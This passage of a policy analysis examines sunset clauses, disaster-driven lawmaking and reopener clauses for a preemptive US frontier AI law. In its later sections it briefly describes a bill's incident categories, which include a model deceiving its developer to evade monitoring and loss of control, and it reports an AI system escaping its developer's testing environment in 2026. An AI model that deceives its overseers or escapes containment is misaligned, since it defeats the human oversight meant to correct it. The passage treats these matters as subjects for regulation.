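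Pressure from developers would not be enough if the Under Secretary, like the EPA, lacked the money and staff to do the reviews. The FRONTIER Act authorizes no funding for these reviews.

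## Sunset clauses: credit reporting and internet taxes

With a sunset clause, preemption lapses even if the agency has done all its work on time, so Congress has to decide again whether to keep the states out. Congress set end dates for its 1996 ban on state credit-reporting laws and its 1998 ban on state internet taxes. It later made both bans permanent, as it did with its ban on state regulation of tobacco advertising after that ban expired in 1969. Consumers got a lot in return for the credit-reporting ban, while most renewals of the internet tax ban changed only the end date.

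### The credit-reporting deal of 2003

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 governs the files that credit bureaus keep on people and sell to lenders and insurers. At first it preempted only inconsistent state laws. In 1996, according to Consumer Reports' *2003 Changes to the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, Congress gave consumers new rights to accurate reports and, in exchange, temporarily stopped states from passing stronger protections on certain subjects. These included what a credit report may contain, how quickly a bureau must investigate a disputed entry, and how affiliated companies share customer information.

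The bar on state laws would end on January 1, 2004, but the federal duties would continue. The Congressional Research Service (2003) gave Congress three options: let the bar expire, renew some or all of it for a set time, or make some or all of it permanent. Even if the bar had expired, states would still have faced limits. Mondaq's *The FACT Acts Effect on Federal Preemption* explains that, on affiliate sharing and the duties of companies that supply credit data, only state laws enacted after that date and more protective than the federal act would have escaped preemption.

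Mortgage lenders warned Congress that letting the FCRA provisions expire could make credit harder to get and more expensive, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Industry, Consumer Groups Clash Over Extension of FCRA Provisions* (2003). An insurers' trade group told Insurance Journal (2003) that permanent renewal was "one of our highest legislative priorities in 2003". In August, California passed a law limiting how banks share customer data with their affiliates, an example of what might follow if the provisions expired.

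Because the companies needed a bill, others could ask for provisions in it. The Senate Banking Committee held six days of hearings between May and July, on subjects including identity theft and errors in credit reports. Both chambers ended up revisiting the entire act, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). President Bush signed the result, the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act (FACT Act), on December 4.

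Consumers gained the right to a free annual report from each national credit bureau, which several states already required. Victims of identity theft could put a fraud alert on their files and make bureaus block entries that a thief had created. Industry got a permanent bar on state law, which Congress extended to some state laws on identity theft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2003).

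The deal nearly came too late. Congress had given the Federal Reserve Board and the FTC sixty days to choose a starting date for the new preemption provisions, but the old ones would expire in less than a month. The agencies used an emergency form of rulemaking to start the new provisions on December 31, one day before the old ones expired.

The end date forced companies to make concessions for preemption twice, in 1996 and again in 2003. They have not had to do so a third time because preemption no longer expires. The history of credit freezes suggests what the public gave up. The FACT Act left states free to let people freeze their credit files, which stops a thief from opening accounts in their names. Nearly every state passed a freeze law within a few years, and in 2018 Congress made freezes free nationwide.

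On the subjects the bar covers, states have had to argue about its limits instead. Colorado and New York passed laws in 2023 to keep medical debt off credit reports. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had concluded in 2022 that the federal act allowed such laws, but in October 2025 it took the opposite view. If the bar had come up for renewal every seven years or so, Congress would probably have had to settle the question itself.

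### Eight extensions of the internet tax ban

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred state and local governments from imposing new taxes on internet access, such as a sales tax on a monthly internet bill. It also barred them from taxing an online purchase more heavily than the same purchase in a shop. Congress deliberately created no federal tax to replace the state ones, so this was null preemption. Thirteen states that already taxed internet access could continue.

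The ban on internet taxes was originally set to last three years. The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* lists the eight extensions that followed and the law that made the ban permanent.

| When Congress acted | New end date | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2001 | November 2003 | Nothing |
| December 2004 | November 2007 | The ban covered DSL but not internet phone calls |
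| October 2007 | November 2014 | A new definition of internet access, and no more protection for states that had repealed their old taxes |
| September 2014 | December 11, 2014 | Nothing |
| December 2014 | October 2015 | Nothing |
| September 2015 | December 11, 2015 | Nothing |
| December 2015 | December 22, 2015 | Nothing |
| December 2015 | October 2016 | Nothing |
| February 2016 | None | The remaining old state taxes had to end by June 30, 2020 |

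Congress reconsidered the substance of the ban in only two of the eight extensions. The first was in 2004. By then, some states had begun to tax DSL, which carries internet data over telephone lines, on the theory that it was a telecommunications service and therefore outside the ban. Congress brought DSL under the ban and made clear that states could tax phone calls made over the internet. The second was in 2007, after months of hearings and debates, according to The Tax Adviser (2015). Without an end date, the dispute over DSL might have continued in state courts for years.

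Congress extended the internet tax ban five times in 2014 and 2015, each time as part of a law that funded the government, and one extension lasted eleven days. In 2014 several senators tried to combine the renewal with a bill that would let states collect sales tax from out-of-state online shops. The two subjects had little to do with each other, but the senators' bill had stalled and the tax ban was about to expire.

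Congress also missed the deadline twice, passing the first extension weeks late and the second, in 2004, thirteen months late, according to the dates of the amending laws in the Multistate Tax Commission's *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2023). Congress backdated the second extension to the day the old ban had ended, so a state that had passed a new tax during the gap would have lost it. States could expect the same next time, so they had little reason to pass a new tax during a lapse.

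The final bargain gave the states much less than consumers had won in 2003. Only seven states still taxed internet access by then, collecting about $563 million a year, and the bargain let them continue for four more years. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities had argued in *Congress Should End* that Congress should lift the ban on these taxes, partly because they pay for public services. By one estimate, states could raise up to $6.5 billion a year without the ban, assuming that every state and local government applied its sales tax to internet access.

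The main reason for the ban on internet taxes was to protect a young industry whose growth helped everyone connected to it. That reason was much weaker by 2016, when most Americans were online. Congress made the ban permanent anyway, probably because letting it expire would have looked like a tax increase on every household with an internet connection. A sunset clause helps the side that can accept expiry, and few members of Congress were prepared to defend letting the ban lapse.

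### Surveillance and cybersecurity laws that did expire

Surveillance law is a useful comparison because Congress has sometimes let provisions expire on schedule. After September 11, 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act expanded the government's power to collect business records and to follow a suspect who changes phones. These powers and a related one from 2004 were due to end in December 2005, but Congress extended them several times, through June 1, 2015 (Liu, 2021, *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*).

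In 2013 the press reported that the National Security Agency was using the business-records power to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. The next end date gave critics a chance to seek changes. The powers lapsed for a day, and Congress then renewed them with new limits on what the government could collect. They expired again in March 2020, and Congress had not restored them a year later.

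The government kept some of its surveillance powers even after this expiry. The U.S. Department of Justice told two senators that the law on business records and roving wiretaps had reverted to its wording of October 25, 2001, the day before the PATRIOT Act became law. The newer powers also remained available for investigations that had begun before the expiry. These remaining powers may be why the government could tolerate the expiry.

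A larger surveillance program, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, lapsed on June 12 this year. It lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies, and the government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that Congress had passed several short extensions and seemed to be moving toward a three-year deal with moderate privacy reforms. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence, and Democrats refused to renew the program while Pulte remained his pick.

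Collection continued after the authority expired, because a court had approved it for a year and the statute lets such an approval remain in force for its full term. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports one calculation that collection can continue until March 17, 2027. In early December Congress had still not renewed the law. An end date puts little pressure on anyone if the expired power can still be used for another nine months.

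The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability when they share information about cyberattacks with the government or one another. It expired on September 30, 2025, despite broad support in both parties. CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026) reports that it lapsed for six weeks, then again for a few days around the start of February. The February law renewed it "without substantive changes", according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reports that a further stopgap moved the end date to December 11.

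Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee in charge, has blocked a longer renewal because he wants the bill to forbid officials from pressing social media companies to remove speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of security companies, told Roll Call that existing members share about as much as before but that the uncertainty may have discouraged new ones. He also said the law would benefit from new definitions for AI, such as one covering attackers who use distillation to copy a company's model. Congress has spent more than a year dealing with the law's expiry and has not made that update.

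The June 2026 AI draft, GAAIA, would have renewed the cyber law too. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists it among the bipartisan bills the sponsors included in their text. A preemptive AI law with its own end date could easily end up like the cyber law, renewed a few months at a time in bills about something else.

### Whether an end date makes legislators think again

The law professor Jacob Gersen argued for end dates in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). A legislature that faces a new and poorly understood risk can act on what it knows, watch the results, and decide again with better information. If the first law was a mistake, it expires on its own. Gersen also argued that temporary laws give Congress more power over the executive branch, since officials have to ask Congress to renew their authority.

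Rebecca Kysar, a tax law professor, was much more skeptical in *Lasting Legislation* (2011). She argued that end dates lead the same interest groups to lobby and donate every time a provision comes up for renewal. Congress seldom uses the occasion to study whether the provision works and seldom lets it expire. The tax credit for business research fits her description well. Congress created it as a temporary measure in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015.

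Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about 35 other states followed within five years. These laws closed agencies and licensing boards on set dates unless the legislature reviewed and renewed them. About a dozen states later repealed or suspended their laws because the reviews took a lot of staff time and closed few important agencies. Reformers had also hoped that states would stop licensing some occupations. In *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States* (2015), Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found eight cases of this in forty years. One was in Alabama, which dropped its barber license in 1983 and brought it back thirty years later.

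A review can improve an agency without closing it, so counting closures is too strict a test. Preemption, too, should be judged by whether renewal changes the rule. The credit-reporting renewal of 2003 and the internet tax renewals of 2004 and 2007 changed the rules, as Gersen hoped renewals would. The five later tax renewals, and apparently every renewal of the cyber law so far, did not.

Repeated lobbying, which Kysar criticizes, can also have a benefit when the temporary provision is a bar on state law. Hills wanted businesses to be the ones that have to go to Congress. If developers must return every few years to keep their protection from state law, Congress can ask them to accept better safety rules in exchange. The danger is that legislators will instead trade renewal for campaign contributions or votes on unrelated bills, and the public will get nothing.

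### What remains after the expiry date

These cases differ mostly in what the law would have been after the sunset date. If the old bar on state credit-reporting laws had expired, the federal duties would have stayed in force and states could have added to them. Companies therefore had a lot to lose from a delay in renewing the bar, while consumer groups had very little. An AI law could set its end date in three ways.

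| What ends | What remains | Who gains from delay | Who must bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the bar on state law | The federal duties | People who want stricter rules | Developers |
| Only the federal duties | The bar on state law | Developers that want fewer rules | People who want regulation |
| Both, as in GAAIA | State law, if there is any | It depends on the states | Usually both sides |

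If only the bar on state laws expires, people who want stricter rules can refuse a bad offer. The federal duties continue even if Congress renews nothing, and states can pass laws where the federal standard is outdated or incomplete. Developers who want the bar renewed therefore have to offer these advocates more than they would get by letting it expire.

Ending only the federal duties would have the opposite effect. A developer would then face neither federal nor state rules on the subject, so its lobbyists would only have to block a vote on renewal. None of the 2026 bills openly proposes this, but Congress could still do it by making the bar on state rules permanent and the federal program temporary, perhaps because the budget committees want an end date on the spending.

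Under GAAIA, both would have ended together. If California, New York and Illinois could then enforce their frontier AI laws again the same day, developers would face three overlapping sets of duties. *Tua v. Carriere* (1886) suggests that they could. In that case, the Supreme Court held that a Louisiana insolvency law came back into operation, without a new vote in Louisiana, when Congress repealed the federal bankruptcy act that had suspended it. A developer might argue that under GAAIA states could not "continue in effect" their laws on model development, which sounds more final than a suspension. Congress could prevent that argument by adding a sentence to the statute on whether state laws take effect again when preemption ends.

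If the state laws did not come back, developers would have no frontier safety duties for a year or more, and they might prefer that to renewal. If the laws did come back, developers would lose their single standard, and safety advocates would lose the federal auditors and incident reports.

That balance seems fair, but it gives both sides a strong reason to renew the law and change only its expiration date. Neither side wants the law to lapse, so if they can't agree on a new version and a spending bill is about to pass, Congress uses that bill to extend the old text for a year. This keeps both the outdated rule and the bar on state law. Safety advocates could resist an extension more easily if only the bar were about to end, since they would not be risking the federal duties. They still might not succeed, because members of Congress who oppose the extension would have to vote against the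 bill that funds the government.

### Whether three years is long enough

Even a three-year term, which sounds short for a statute, seems long given how fast AI changes. At the threefold yearly rate used earlier, the computation needed for a dangerous ability falls 27-fold over three years and 243-fold over five, which is a strong reason to keep the term short.

Agencies write rules more slowly than that. In 2009, GAO examined 16 federal rules and found that they had taken about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen. Under the June draft before the U.S. House of Representatives, no auditor could start work until a new federal center had written licensing rules and granted the auditor a license. The draft required large developers to hire a licensed auditor within a year of enactment, but it gave the center no separate deadline for writing the rules.

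If Congress had passed the draft at the end of 2026, licensing rules written at the average pace would have been finished at the end of 2030, a year after the whole system expired. If the center had matched the pace of the fastest rules in the GAO study, audits could have started in December 2027 and continued every six months, allowing four rounds before the system expired. Congress would have had to write the renewal during 2029 with results from perhaps three of them. A new president would also have taken office in January 2029 and might have replaced the officials who ran the program.

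Gersen's argument depends on legislators learning something before they decide again. They would learn something from three rounds of audits, but missing one deadline at the start could leave them with no audits to learn from.

States need less time than federal agencies, but passing a law and bringing it into force can still take a year or two. A California senator introduced SB 53 in January 2025, the governor signed it in September, and it took effect the following January. That timeline excludes the work on a tougher bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. New York's RAISE Act was introduced in March 2025, and its duties start in January 2027, nearly two years later. Some legislatures meet too rarely to respond quickly. The Texas legislature holds a regular session only in odd-numbered years, so after an expiry in December 2029 it would not meet in regular session until January 2031.

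States could shorten the gap by passing laws in advance that take effect on the end date. The credit-reporting act discouraged this because, on the subjects it released, it protected only state laws enacted after that date. GAAIA might have prevented it too, because it did not let states "establish" a law on model development while the bar was in force. A better clause would let states enact such laws at any time but not enforce them until the end date. Developers could then read the state laws they would face, which would give them a much better reason to bargain early.

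Congress could also delay the start of the three years until the first federal rules took effect, and let states keep their powers until then. Legislators would then have three full years of experience to judge. A slow agency would postpone developers' protection from state law instead of using up the trial period, so developers would want the agency to have enough staff to finish its rules.

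## Accidents as triggers for new rules

An end date makes Congress revisit a law on a date set in advance. A disaster can do the same without any clause in the statute, because it puts a neglected subject in the news and gives legislators a reason to act. Disasters have had very uneven results in nuclear power, railroads and aviation, where federal law already displaces most state safety rules. If the first serious AI accident were certain to bring Congress back, a preemptive AI law might not need any other device.

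### What Birkland found

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland described "focusing events" as sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm, or show that greater harm is possible, in a particular place or community. The public and policymakers learn of them at almost the same time.

Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He measured newspaper coverage and congressional testimony, tested whether attention rose with the damage, and recorded what witnesses discussed. He included events that drew little reaction, which makes his results more useful than a list of famous disasters.

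Disasters drew Congress's attention, but its response depended heavily on who was already organized. A community of scientists and engineers had proposals for reducing earthquake damage. No comparable group existed for hurricanes, so Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims.

Oil spills are the most relevant of his cases. By 1989 Congress had failed for about 14 years to agree on a spill liability law, partly because members disagreed over whether it should preempt state law. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska that March, which strengthened the opponents of preemption. In August 1990 Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which let states impose stricter liability of their own.

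In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland asked whether governments learn from such events. He found some evidence that they do, particularly in aviation security, but learning was far from automatic. Groups often used a disaster to promote ideas they already had.

Attention is easier to measure than legal change, and Birkland did not estimate how often disasters lead to changes in the law in a preempted field. The well-documented accidents are too few to estimate that rate from, but they do suggest what makes an update more likely.

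### Fukushima: fast orders and a weaker rule

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. American states could not respond with their own safety rules, because the Supreme Court had held in 1983 that only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked a group of its senior staff to review American plants, and they made twelve recommendations that July. On March 12, 2012, a year after the tsunami, the NRC issued three binding orders. They required plants to prepare portable equipment for a long loss of power, install better gauges on their spent fuel pools, and, if their reactors were similar to those at Fukushima, have reliable vents. The NRC could move this quickly because it can change a plant's license by order, without first writing a general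 regulation.

The permanent regulation took until 2019. The staff's final draft would have required plants to protect their emergency equipment against the floods and earthquakes estimated in recent studies. That January, the commissioners voted three to two to remove this requirement and deal with the new estimates plant by plant. Commissioner Jeff Baran objected that plants could go on preparing for hazards that engineers had calculated decades earlier. By then, nearly eight years after the accident, there was probably much less public pressure to keep the stronger version.

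### Chatsworth: a mandate that took twelve years

On September 12, 2008, a commuter train ran a red signal in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The engineer had been sending text messages. The National Transportation Safety Board had been recommending automatic braking for this kind of error since a 1969 collision in Connecticut.

President Bush signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act less than five weeks after the crash. It required the main freight and passenger railroads to install automatic braking, known as positive train control, on many of their lines by the end of 2015. The crash helped to finish the legislation, and Congress could act within weeks because each chamber had already passed its own version of the bill.

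Most railroads were far behind as the deadline approached, and some warned that they would stop carrying passengers and certain chemicals rather than break the law. In October 2015 Congress gave them until the end of 2018, with up to two more years for those that met certain conditions. Only five months earlier, an Amtrak derailment in Philadelphia had killed eight people, and investigators said the system would have prevented it. Railroads did not have the system working on all the required track until December 2020.

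### East Palestine: still no act

In February 2023, a wheel bearing overheated and failed on a Norfolk Southern train in East Palestine, Ohio. Progressive Railroading's *Rail safety a top concern at House subcommittee hearing* reports that 38 cars derailed, 11 of them carrying hazardous materials. Days later, responders burned toxic chemicals from five tank cars, and a dark cloud spread over the town.

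A Senate committee approved a Railway Safety Act within months, by 16 votes to 11 (Office of Sen. Cantwell, *Bipartisan Railway Safety Bill Passes Cantwell-Led Commerce Committee in 16-11 Vote*, 2023). Neither that bill nor its successor reached a Senate floor vote. Senators introduced a third version in February 2026 (Trains, *Senators introduce new version of Railway Safety Act*, 2026).

The 2026 version of the rail safety bill had unusually good prospects. President Trump endorsed it in May, when he was seeking union support for Republicans in the midterm elections, and a House committee voted 54 to 11 to add it to a large transportation bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026). A month later the transportation bill had stalled, partly over highway funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Highway Bill in Limbo Over EV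 Fees, Rail Safety, Senate Timing* (2026), which also mentions a crowded Senate calendar.

In July the Transportation Secretary urged senators to attach the rail measure to either the full transportation bill or a short extension of existing law. Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs one of the committees involved, was leaning against adding it to an extension, according to *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language* (Ogozalek and Marquette, 2026). Congress passed an extension, which the president signed on September 2, according to *Capitol Hill Passenger Rail News Roundup* (Jeans-Gail, 2026). In late November Senator Maria Cantwell, who was preparing to lead the Commerce Committee again, said the bill was "absolutely" a priority in an interview for *Rail safety legislation within reach for Senate Democrats* (Datoc and Sivak, 2026). Congress has still not passed the rail measure,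 nearly four years after the derailment.

The bill would require detectors for overheated bearings every 15 miles on average, compared with about every 25 miles now, according to the Office of Rep. Deluzio's *Deluzio Statement on Advancing His ‘Railway Safety Act’ Through Must-Pass Transportation Bill* (2026). That provision addresses the cause of the accident, but others do not. This is the main complaint of the Association of American Railroads (2026), the industry's trade group, which called them "extraneous mandates" that would raise costs. The objection is fair for at least the two-person crew minimum, since the East Palestine train had two crew members and a trainee. Adding the crew requirement brought the bill union support but also more opposition from the railroads.

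Federal regulators did less than they could have. The Federal Railroad Administration responded to the bearing failure with a nonbinding advisory. In 2024 the Transportation Department finished a rule on giving emergency crews electronic information about a train's hazardous cargo, but Congress had ordered it in 2015.

| Accident | What was ready beforehand | First major federal change | What happened later |
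|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima, 2011 | A regulator that could issue binding orders | Orders after 12 months | The NRC dropped part of the lasting rule in 2019 |
| Chatsworth, 2008 | A bill that had passed both chambers in different versions | An act after five weeks | Railroads finished the work in 2020 |
| East Palestine, 2023 | No bill close to passing | No comprehensive act after 46 months | Supporters plan to try again in the next Congress |

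Other accidents suggest that Congress is slow unless it has a text ready. Congress took more than five years to amend the railroad preemption clause after the Minot derailment. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., killing 67 people. Almost two years later, in November 2026, Senator Ted Cruz announced a deal on a stalled bill that would require all planes in busy airspace to broadcast their location, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*.

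### What a reopener does

Congress can decide in advance who must respond to an AI accident and by when, even though it can't prepare a finished bill for an accident nobody has imagined. A reopener is a clause that requires or permits an official to reconsider a rule when a defined event occurs.

Pollution permits offer a working model. Under the Clean Air Act, a large factory needs an operating permit, which typically lasts five years. If a new federal requirement applies to the factory while the permit has at least three years left, the state agency must reopen the permit and add the requirement within 18 months. The agency reopens only the affected part, so the factory's other duties continue. Under the Clean Water Act, an agency may change a permit early if new information would have justified different conditions.

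The air permit rules also cover cases where a state agency fails to act. If the EPA finds cause to reopen a permit, it notifies the state agency, which normally has 90 days to propose a decision. If the agency doesn't propose one, the EPA can itself change or end the permit after giving notice.

Reopener clauses usually update one factory's permit to match an existing standard. A reopener in an AI law would have to make an official reconsider the standard itself, which affects every developer and will attract more lobbying.

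An emergency power lets an official stop a particular danger immediately, usually at one company and for a limited time. It doesn't change the general rule, even if the emergency happened because the rule was too weak.

### What happens after an incident under the FRONTIER Act

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives defines a "critical safety incident" as any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out.
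- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

Most items on this list do not require anyone to be hurt, which is a strength. But discovering that a model has a dangerous new ability does not count as an incident.

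Developers must report incidents to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident.

The Under Secretary may then order one of the largest developers to undergo an assessment outside the usual schedule. Separately, the outside assessor must file a supplemental report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, for instance because the model has shown a new ability. The developer has seven days to tell the assessor what it will do, and the assessor has another seven to judge whether that is enough. This process is fast, but it reopens only one company's assessment.

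The Secretary of Commerce can also suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lapses after 45 days at most. A final order needs a written finding and lapses after 90 days, although the Secretary can renew it on a new finding. An order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, unless the order says otherwise, so a developer could not easily avoid the order through distillation.

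Suppose a model helps criminals cause more than $1 billion in damage in 2029 because of a weakness that no required test covers. The Secretary suspends the model and the developer fixes it. If the Secretary doesn't renew the final order, all restrictions end within 135 days of the first order. Other developers remain under the same minimum requirements, and their models may have the same weakness. The Under Secretary can add a test, but the bill doesn't move the yearly review forward or require it to cover the incident.

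Section 9 makes no exception for incidents, so the bar on state law would also stay in place. Congress would receive notice of the emergency orders and a yearly summary of reported incidents, but it would not have to act on them, just as the numerous hearings after the East Palestine derailment did not require it to act.

### How policy changed in 2026 without a disaster

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unprecedented cyber abilities. Bullock describes a remarkable shift in policy afterward. After months of dismissing concerns about AI and national security, the White House created the voluntary testing program led by the National Security Agency, and senior officials considered requiring developers to get a license before releasing a frontier model. Representative Trahan wrote that Mythos had motivated her to support GAAIA.

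On June 12 the administration issued the export-control order that in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. The government acted on a reported vulnerability and what the model might do, without waiting for mass casualties.

An AI system broke out of its developer's testing environment in July, the same week the FRONTIER Act was introduced. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Trahan, Representative Erin Houchin cited the breakout as a reason for the bill, calling it "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors."

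These events fit Birkland's definition, which includes events that only reveal the possibility of greater harm. They also show that officials need not wait for deaths before reopening the rules under an AI law. But the binding action came from the executive branch, which could act alone, while Congress had still not passed a frontier AI law by early December. The April shift also depended on Anthropic's decision to announce what its model could do. If a more secretive company had built the same model, officials might have learned about it much later.

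The FRONTIER Act would create a more orderly process for any repeat of the June order. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only by issuing an emergency order. The developer would be told the reasons and could request a hearing. The order would not, however, change the general requirements.

### A sample reopener

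Congress could add a clause along these lines:

1. "A reopening event is a critical safety incident, a model's escape from a testing environment, or a published finding by a federal testing body that a frontier model has a dangerous ability the current requirements do not address."
2. "The Under Secretary must publish a notice within 14 days of learning of a reopening event. If the Under Secretary does not, the attorneys general of any three states may publish it."
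3. "Within 180 days of the notice, the Under Secretary must issue a requirement that addresses the hazard, or publish a decision, with evidence, that the existing requirements are enough."
4. "If the Under Secretary does neither, states may regulate that hazard from the next day. Any state law enacted before the Under Secretary acts may stay in force for at least two years. All federal requirements continue."

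The state attorneys general are included because of the light-bulb dispute, in which the Department of Energy decided for itself whether it had missed its deadline. Under the FRONTIER Act, they could already choose to receive incident reports, so they would often know about an event as soon as the Under Secretary did. The 180 days match the time the bill gives the Under Secretary to write the first framework requirements.

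The option to change nothing also matters, because lawmakers can overreact to an accident or use it to pass unrelated provisions, as the railroads say is happening after the East Palestine derailment. An official who thinks the rules are adequate could say so and give the evidence.

### An incident nobody detects

Suppose a thief copies a model's weights in January 2028 and the developer finds out a year later. The clause has no effect during that year, because a theft can't trigger it until the theft is discovered. Only a scheduled review might lead to better security in the meantime.

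The clause could even make detection less likely, because it gives developers a reason not to search very hard for thefts. Reporting one may bring stricter requirements on the developer and, if the Under Secretary then misses the deadline, new state laws. Large penalties for late reports would help only if someone eventually discovers the theft.

Employees are the people most likely to know about an incident. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the FRONTIER Act lets any member of the public report an incident confidentially but contains none of GAAIA's whistleblower protections. An engineer who reported a theft could lose her job. The Under Secretary also must review developers' reports but not the public's. Congress should fix both problems before relying on a reopener.

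### An incident the developer disputes

Suppose attackers damage an electricity grid in 2029 after consulting a frontier model. The bill's definition requires that the model "materially contribute" to the harm. The developer says its model did not, because the attackers could have done the same with public tools. The Under Secretary agrees and publishes no notice, but three attorneys general do publish one.

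The developer will probably sue, and the 180 days should keep running during the lawsuit. This is fairly safe because a notice only starts a review. Nobody has to prove that the model caused the attack, and the Under Secretary can preserve the bar on state law by explaining why the current requirements are enough. The states regain power only if the Under Secretary publishes nothing, which anyone can check. A court could still cancel a notice that had no factual basis.

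The clause is weaker against an official who publishes a two-page decision with hardly any evidence. A court could reject the decision, as the Eighth Circuit rejected the FCC's reasons for keeping its rule on top television stations, but the states would remain barred until it did. Congress could treat a poorly supported decision as no decision, though developers and states would then litigate how much evidence is enough.

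### A near miss

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made much the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board. In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration and NASA responded by setting up a confidential system that collects reports of near misses and shares the lessons across the industry.

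A clause that required deaths or damage would repeat the 1974 mistake. The FRONTIER Act might cover an escape like the one in July as a loss of control, but it doesn't define that term, and a developer could argue that it regained control within minutes. The sample clause names escapes from testing environments to avoid that argument.

As drafted, though, it may cover too much. If developers report forty minor escapes a year, a small office could spend all its time publishing decisions about them and miss the deadline for a serious one. Congress could require a review only when an escaped model reaches outside systems, or when developers report a third escape of the same kind within twelve months. The Under Secretary would have to publish running totals for each kind of escape so the attorneys general could tell when the third had occurred.
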